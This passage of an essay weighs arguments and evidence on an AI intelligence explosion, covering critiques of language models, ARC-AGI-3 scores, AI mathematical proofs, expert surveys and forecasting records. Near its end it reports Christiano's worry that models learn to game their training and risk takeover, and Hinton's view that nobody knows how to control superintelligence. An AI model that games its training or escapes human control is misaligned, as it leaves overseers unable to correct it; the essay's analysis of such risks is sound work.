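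An obvious reply is that evolution gave people a head start. LeCun often points out that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they already have excellent vision. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. His argument seems right, and it suggests that a better way of learning exists. But it doesn't show that AI needs one to do AI research, because a company has to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow.

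Sutskever also predicted that making models 100 times bigger would not transform everything and that progress would again depend on research. No public model has tested the prediction about size. According to Kaplan, better algorithms mattered more than bigger training runs in 2026, which supports the prediction about research. But the gains came from improving language models, not from any known replacement for them.

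### Models of the world

LeCun has argued since *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that AI needs to learn how the world works, and that predicting text is the wrong way to do it. Sutton agrees that predicting text is the wrong way. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they never change in response to unexpected events. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton adds that AI can plan in Go and mathematics because people supply the rules. He couldn't think of a system that had learned its own model of the world and then planned with it, though he suspected that one existed. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) is such a system. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves in chess and Go without being told the rules, and planned with those predictions.

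ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests the same ability in language models. It puts an agent into small puzzle games without explaining the controls, the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%. Sutton might have expected this result. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in its best setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules as logical statements, invented a shorthand for tracking the game state, and used both to plan.

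That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't form a model of an unfamiliar world or learn from surprises. But it may overstate their general ability. Lambert explained in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that AI companies treat popular tests as training goals and pay for practice data that looks almost the same as the tests. They had five months to do this for ARC-AGI-3.

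Puzzle games also have simple, fixed rules, whereas a robot has to cope with friction and with motors that wear out. Sutton thinks any simulation leaves out nearly all of this. When an interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with Sutton, replied that their engineers had to keep finding and correcting the simulator's mistakes. Sutskever thinks a robot that picks up new physical skills as quickly as a person is still far off, and nothing in ARC-AGI-3 contradicts this. The lack of such robots would hold back the chip-production loop and much of the economy, but a software intelligence explosion could happen without them.

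### Learning on the job

Sutton's main complaint is that a language model's weights, the adjustable settings in its network, never change after release. People learn all the time, and he finds it odd that anyone expects expert performance from a system that has stopped learning.

Training a model on each new experience tends to cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which the update damages what the model already knew. The programming tool Cursor avoids the problem by collecting data from many users and updating its models in large batches. Javed objects that this doesn't help someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change when the model learns something new. He would also regularly add new units with random weights to the network. Javed thinks developers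 would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, and nobody has shown publicly that they work at the scale of a frontier model.

Models can already adapt without changing their weights by using their context, the text available to them. Patel raised this with Sutton, giving the example of a model that notices its approach to a mathematics problem is failing and tries another. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on this kind of memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in December with a similar setup, compared with 70.3% under the standard rules, where a model can carry forward only its own notes. Part of the apparent inability to learn was therefore poor record-keeping, which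 ordinary software could fix.

But becoming good at a job takes much longer than finishing a puzzle game. Patel guessed that a new researcher at Sutskever's company becomes useful after about six months. No published test checks whether a model with frozen weights and good notes can improve at a job for that long. Sutton is right that the weights stay fixed after release and seems to be wrong that models can't adapt without changing them, but it isn't yet known whether they can adapt well enough over months.

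Karpathy said in October 2025 that fixing the weaknesses of AI agents, including their lack of continual training, would take about a decade. It's too early to check that prediction. Lambert was confident in 2025 that companies would solve continual training. He thought control was the harder problem, because a model that changes while people are using it doesn't go through the usual safety training.

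### Reliability over long tasks

LeCun has a simple argument that language models must fail at long tasks. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)^n

Yann LeCun has argued that if each token an autoregressive language model generates has an independent probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1% and 10,000 tokens, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign.

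The weak point of LeCun's formula is its assumption that the model can't recover from mistakes. If the model catches and corrects 99.9% of those mistakes, its chance of success rises to 99%. Models that reason at length do correct themselves, and they now finish tasks far longer than 10,000 tokens. The formula therefore no longer works as an argument that long tasks are impossible, though it still describes what happens when nothing reveals the mistake.

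In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord found that METR's results roughly fit a constant risk of failure per minute of task length. On that pattern, a model with a 50% time horizon of one working week succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. If horizons keep doubling every 110 days, the 99% horizon would reach a full working day in about 14 months. This suggests that reliability improves along with other capabilities. But the figures Naam collected from inside OpenAI and Google imply far shorter horizons on real work, so the calculation could be much too optimistic.

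Some of the remaining failures are strange. Sutskever describes a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then fixes that one by bringing back the first. He suspects that developers choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on, and that the models then generalise badly to anything else. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan, also reported that AI agents ran 15 real businesses for 77 hours and all of them lost money, although few new businesses make a profit in three days.

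Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks won't be trustworthy until developers combine them with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) offers some support. Their purely symbolic system scored 13% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each, and 31.5% when combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 contest with a score of 24%. But GPT-6 Astra came up with its own symbols while playing ARC-AGI-3. Marcus and his opponents could each count that as a success for their side, so his claim would be testable only if he specified which combinations of neural networks and symbols count.

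### What the mathematical results show

In mathematics, two earlier doubts about AI are now out of date. In April 2025 Lambert predicted that AI wouldn't become intelligent enough to cause "seismic shifts" in any domain, and critics at the time often asked why models that had read nearly everything had made no discoveries. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), list a series of results that began in May, when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős.

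The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) calls it the moment people realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of human thinking.

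It is less clear whether the proof contains a great new idea. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof has passed several independent checks, but that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to over 250,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight and that this one doesn't. That is a reasonable complaint in mathematics, but a better training method would be useful to a company even if nobody understood it.

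The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October is better evidence of originality. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. It's therefore no longer plausible that current methods can only rearrange what people already know.

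The usual reply is that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the answers. Sutton had already drawn this distinction in September 2025, when he told Patel that the physical world has to be learned while mathematical consequences can be computed. Lambert likewise wrote in a 2025 essay that AI had beaten people by the most where the training environment was the entire domain, as in Go. That reasoning should have led him to expect a seismic shift in mathematics, but his prediction ruled one out.

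The reply is right about choosing questions, because people had posed all of these problems, some of them long ago. Its argument about judgement in general is weaker, because Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that it will be useful. Searching for a long proof therefore involves many decisions without an automatic score, as AI research does.

### Judgement about what to research

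Sutskever, who has one of the field's best records of choosing research directions, told Patel that he looks for beauty, simplicity and the right inspiration from the brain. These qualities give him a "top-down belief" that helps him persist with an idea when experiments contradict it. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug, so a researcher who always trusts the data will abandon good ideas. If he is right, this kind of judgement is hard to train with automatic scores, because it matters most when the scores are misleading.

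Lambert similarly argues that small improvements to a known score would not have led anyone to try training GPT-3 or to scale up reinforcement learning for o1. At the Allen Institute for AI, his team found by luck that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved a model's mathematics. In Interconnects in March 2026, he predicted that models' research ability would level off, much as their writing has, because the range of possible ideas is too wide and the goal too unclear. He thinks narrow work does suit models, and cites Karpathy's autoresearch, a tool that lets agents run experiments to lower a model's prediction error.

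So far this claim has held up better than the other four. Models fell short on this kind of judgement both in METR's November tests and in the case studies of two unpublished papers. But Anthropic's newer models suggest better next steps than its older ones, with no sign yet of the levelling off that Lambert predicts. "Taste" could also become a name for whatever people still do better than models. A fair test would ask models and researchers to rank the same untried ideas, then try all the ideas, including at large scale, and compare how each side's favourites did. Only small versions of this test exist.

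### If an idea is missing

A missing idea wouldn't necessarily stop an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers might find it. Sutskever says that past breakthroughs took little compute. The first transformer experiments used at most 64 chips, equivalent to perhaps two of today's, so a company with a million chips could run about half a million experiments of that size at once. He also thinks human learning proves that a better method is possible, although he says it could be harder to copy if brain cells do more computing than we think. The Unique Games proof shows that AI can invent something new when it is given a specific statement to prove.

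Recognising the right idea among half a million small results may be harder than running the experiments. Patel objected that people built on the transformer because it kept working at larger scales.

Automated researchers might also explore only ideas close to what they already know. Sutskever says that pretrained models are all much alike because they learn from the same data, and he doubts that many copies of even himself would add much. Anthropic's automated safety researchers also converged on similar ideas when they lacked varied starting points. Sutskever suggests making agents compete, so that each has a reason to try something different. But different ideas aren't necessarily good, and open-ended tests so far suggest that agents' ideas lack both variety and quality.

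The third possibility is that AI can't take over all of AI research until someone finds the idea. Suppose people alone would need ten years to find it, and AI makes only half of their work 20 times faster. They would still need more than five years. If AI sped up 90% of the work that much, they would need about a year and a half. Progress could keep speeding up in the meantime, as it already has at Anthropic with models whose weights don't change after release. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If that happens without a new way of learning, then automating most of the work didn't require the missing idea, though a few tasks that still need people could delay the rest.

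If the missing idea is a way to learn as efficiently as people do, finding it could also lead to rapid change without a model improving its own software. Patel imagines copies of one model learning every job in the economy at the same time and pooling what they learn, which people can't do. In his scenario, the model would become superintelligent in practice. Sutskever thinks very rapid economic growth is possible in that case, but he expects many companies to specialise rather than one model to learn everything.

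## How expert opinion and public debate moved

### Early doubts

AI researchers doubted the singularity hypothesis long before large language models existed. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell. They met in California in February 2009. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about both an intelligence explosion and a coming singularity. The panel also suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

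Horvitz and Selman gave little argument for this view, though they mentioned that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress was a good reason to expect a long wait for human-level AI, but a weaker reason to rule out an explosion afterwards. Some panellists wanted more work on what "intelligence explosion" meant.

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a fuller argument in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get the software by understanding the brain, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, partly because they expected the complexity brake to slow both brain science and AI research.

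Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen seemed not to have read his book. He also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than Allen and Greaves thought, because the human genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes. AI Impacts, a research group, objected that Allen hadn't measured how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go, so nobody could tell whether 2045 was too early.

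Developers have since avoided much of this dispute. They didn't need to understand the brain to build systems that can program and prove theorems, so slow progress in neuroscience didn't hold them back. The complexity brake may still apply to AI research, where it means that ideas get harder to find. Whether that prevents an intelligence explosion depends on r.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk from about 2014, Selman said that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds since the panel, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. But Markoff (2016) reported in the New York Times that most AI researchers still discounted the idea of an intelligence explosion.

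### What the surveys asked

Surveys give a less selective picture than panels do. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, which in 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Some judged an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. In this argument, the loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

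Survey respondents also predicted what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows their median answers.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the explosion argument to be broadly correct? | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Will technological progress speed up dramatically within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence? | 20% | 20% | 20% |
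| Within 30 years? | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than people within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Within 30 years? | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The first row makes researchers look more undecided than they were. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the full range of answers for 2016. Only 21% chose "about even", while 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The word "could" made the argument easier to agree with, but the question concerned technology as a whole. Someone who expected a software intelligence explosion and slow progress in medicine and manufacturing might reasonably have disagreed.

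These answers barely changed in seven years, but the expected date of high-level machine intelligence did. In 2022 the combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, the date was 2047. This difference makes sense, because a better chatbot is evidence about how soon machines will match people, but little evidence about how quickly research gets harder after they do. But only about 300 people answered each explosion question in 2023, and they may have given it little thought.

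The forecast dates are unreliable. The 50% point was 34 years away when Grace and colleagues asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence by particular years, but 17 years away when they asked for the year at which the chance would reach 50%. Asking about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. The change between two surveys with the same wording is more informative than either date, because the effects of the wording should largely cancel out.

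### The turn to limits

In late 2024, much of the debate turned to whether making models bigger still made them much better. The Information reported in November that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. At the NeurIPS conference in December, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but the supply of training data from the internet does not.

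A week later OpenAI announced o3, whose gains came mostly from reinforcement learning. Sutskever had been talking about pretraining, and most models released over the following year supported his claim. People who took the reports to mean that AI progress as a whole was stalling were proved wrong within weeks.

AAAI (2025) published a panel report in March, along with a survey of 475 people. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the panel found in current systems, such as poor long-term planning and the inability to learn continuously.

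The headline of Landymore's article called scaling a "dead end", a stronger claim than the survey supports, because a method can be useful without being enough for AGI. The survey question also didn't cover an intelligence explosion, which might begin with systems that fall short of AGI but are good enough at AI research to find the missing methods. Van der Weij adds in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 67% of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked at companies, so the survey provides little evidence about opinion where the largest models are built.

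Doubts about scaling grew after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users found it a small step, and some commentators took it as proof that scaling had failed. GPT-5 was poor evidence for that because it was not the usual big jump in size. METR measured its time horizon at a little over two hours, in line with the trend. The disappointment had more to do with what people expected from the name.

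Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factories had to reorganise around it. Better methods have to become products, and then people and institutions have to change how they work. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. They think AI may transform society, but over decades and with people in control.

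The evidence on adoption has mostly supported them. More than a year and a half after the essay came out, AI still had no clear effect on American productivity. But their best arguments are about how AI spreads through the economy, and an AI company can use its own models without waiting for customers to adopt them. Most of an intelligence explosion could therefore happen before slow adoption did much to restrain it.

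### Two forecasts of an explosion

While some writers stressed the limits, others expected an intelligence explosion within a few years. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He wrote that hundreds of millions of automated researchers might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year.

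In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert called that scenario very unlikely. He noted that it assumes AI will eventually make research 100 times as fast, including the time experiments take. Research could speed up that much only if writing code and using chips efficiently were the main things holding it back. Lambert thought progress depended more on people studying the data and trying things on a hunch.

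He also suggested a test of the forecast. If research compute brought extremely rapid progress, companies would make serving customers a low priority. The test is sensible, but a company that needs money might give chips to customers even when research would bring a better long-term return.

So far, both forecasts have done better than their critics expected. Aschenbrenner predicted that by about 2026 the largest training cluster would use a gigawatt of power and cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon's site at New Carlisle fits both figures. In *AI 2027*, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress during 2026 and triples it at the start of 2027. Cotra's estimate for software progress at Anthropic is in that range, so if METR is right that AI is the main cause, the scenario is roughly on schedule.

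But the scenario's boldest predictions have yet to be tested. It requires AI to make research dozens of times faster by the autumn of 2027, and models are still bad at choosing what to investigate. Getting the first doubling right is weak evidence for the rest, since a forecast with a low ceiling on progress can also predict a doubling.

Kokotajlo became more cautious before the 2026 evidence came in. In November 2025 he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own forecast was now around 2030. METR later estimated that Anthropic's period of faster progress had begun in October. Nobody outside the company could have known this at the time, because one month of faster progress doesn't show up in public test scores.

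### Companies and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on the subject, so the sample probably leaned towards people who took the idea seriously.

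In the interviews, researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate.

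Each group had explanations for why the other was wrong. One company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched earlier objections fail, one after another. Academics said their culture rewards criticism, and anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". The more sceptical participants replied that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies.

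These explanations could all be true, and none of them shows who is right. The researchers' accounts of what would change their minds are more useful. Several were watching METR's time horizons, and one company researcher suggested watching for models that could complete 40-hour tasks, then perhaps five doublings away. By November 2026 the best models had reached about that level. A second round of interviews could show whether the sceptics changed their minds or now demand stronger evidence.

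### The partial return in 2026

By 2026 some of the most prominent people in AI were using the language the 2009 panel had rejected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that "we are now in the singularity". In October Jack Clark of Anthropic told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Both used the word in its loose sense and did not claim that AI was improving itself without human help.

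The September paper by Chan and colleagues is a better guide to what serious researchers would agree on. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, as well as Clark and OpenAI's Pachocki. They also include Horvitz, who set up the 2009 panel, and Sheila McIlraith, who served on it.

They name four frictions that might prevent an explosion, and rate the evidence on each:

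- **Diminishing returns** would probably not prevent one, though the data are limited.
- **Compute and data** might. The evidence on compute is mixed, and the supply of useful data varies greatly between fields.
- **Tasks that are hard to automate** need not prevent one if automation advances fast enough, but nobody has data on which tasks will remain.
- **Processes that take time**, such as long training runs, might, but there is no direct evidence.

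They weigh these against the size of the possible workforce. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. They also argue that since progress would surely slow a great deal with a tenth as many human researchers, adding far more could speed it up a great deal. That doesn't quite follow, because a shortage of chips would hurt a large workforce more than a small one.

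Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to a software intelligence explosion, consistent with existing evidence. They think AI had not yet raised productivity enough to trigger one but was probably getting close. Their conclusion is fairly weak because they give no probability, which may be why people with such different employers could sign it. They want governments to require standard reports on how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to slow an explosion, and prepare for its effects. These measures could be worth taking even if an explosion is unlikely.

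People inside the AI companies also called for action. In July more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

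The warnings also became more urgent. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Forbes Australia reported. His main worry was that models learn to game their training. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. These are informed opinions about danger, not new measurements of the feedback loop.

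Some sceptics were unmoved. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that recent gains come from training on problems with checkable answers and don't give AI everything it needs to improve itself. He compares a closed loop of identical agents to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which makes the sound louder but adds no information. The comparison fits the tests in which agents settled on similar ideas, but it fits a laboratory less well, because experiments keep bringing in new information and people can still redirect the work.

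Salvaggio also quotes Patel's prediction from earlier that month that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of months away, a forecast that can be checked sooner than most in this debate.

### Who gains from which view

Predictions of an intelligence explosion can be good for business. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". Salvaggio points out that METR's report on Anthropic appeared shortly before the company first sold shares to the public. He calls METR independent but says it has close ties to the industry.

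The timing is a reason for caution, especially given the redactions, but METR did the work unpaid. A statement in a securities filing is also more credible than one on a podcast, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. Hinton left Google in 2023, so his warnings are hard to explain as an effort to sell its products.

Critics also suspect a political motive. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Strict testing could make it harder for new companies to catch up. But a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor would hurt the leaders most. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed Amodei's September call, although they are his rivals.

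A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how much progress Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

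Sceptics also have interests. Academics may lose funding or respect if they take the idea seriously, founders of companies with rival methods need investors to believe that current methods will fail, and opponents of regulation have reason to play down the risks. Almost everyone who knows the field well has some stake in it, so examining motives rarely shows who is right, and checking past forecasts is more useful.

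### The record of the forecasters

Most expert forecasts of AI have been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity with 169 participants, including specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

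Expert forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. The combined forecast was 27 years. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came three years after the survey.

Expert opinion had moved a long way by 2025. The institute now runs a regular survey of AI scientists, economists and others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel was divided, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

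Even careful surveys are easy to misread. The average expert on the panel predicted that 23% of the panel would say that the rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030 best matched reality. The panel's first report seemed to present this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who thinks rapid progress is impossible might still expect a fifth of the panel to say it had happened. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, as *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes.

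The panel raised its forecasts only slightly over the following months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. AGI here meant AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on nearly all their non-physical work, in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

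The same experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the horizon at 80% success would reach eight hours by 2030. If that horizon was still about a fifth as long as the one at 50% success, it had already reached eight hours by November.

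People who expected AI to advance quickly did better on this kind of question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the group underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

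Enthusiasts have also been badly wrong. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, and Amodei's forecast that by 2026 or 2027 it would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Amodei's forecast has a year left, but AI agents were still failing at ordinary office work in late 2026.

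Experts underestimated AI progress most on tests and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI has advanced much more slowly at choosing research questions and doing whole jobs, so forecasters who now move all their dates earlier by the same amount may overcorrect. An intelligence explosion depends on both kinds of ability, but the forecasting record so far is almost entirely about tests and mathematics.
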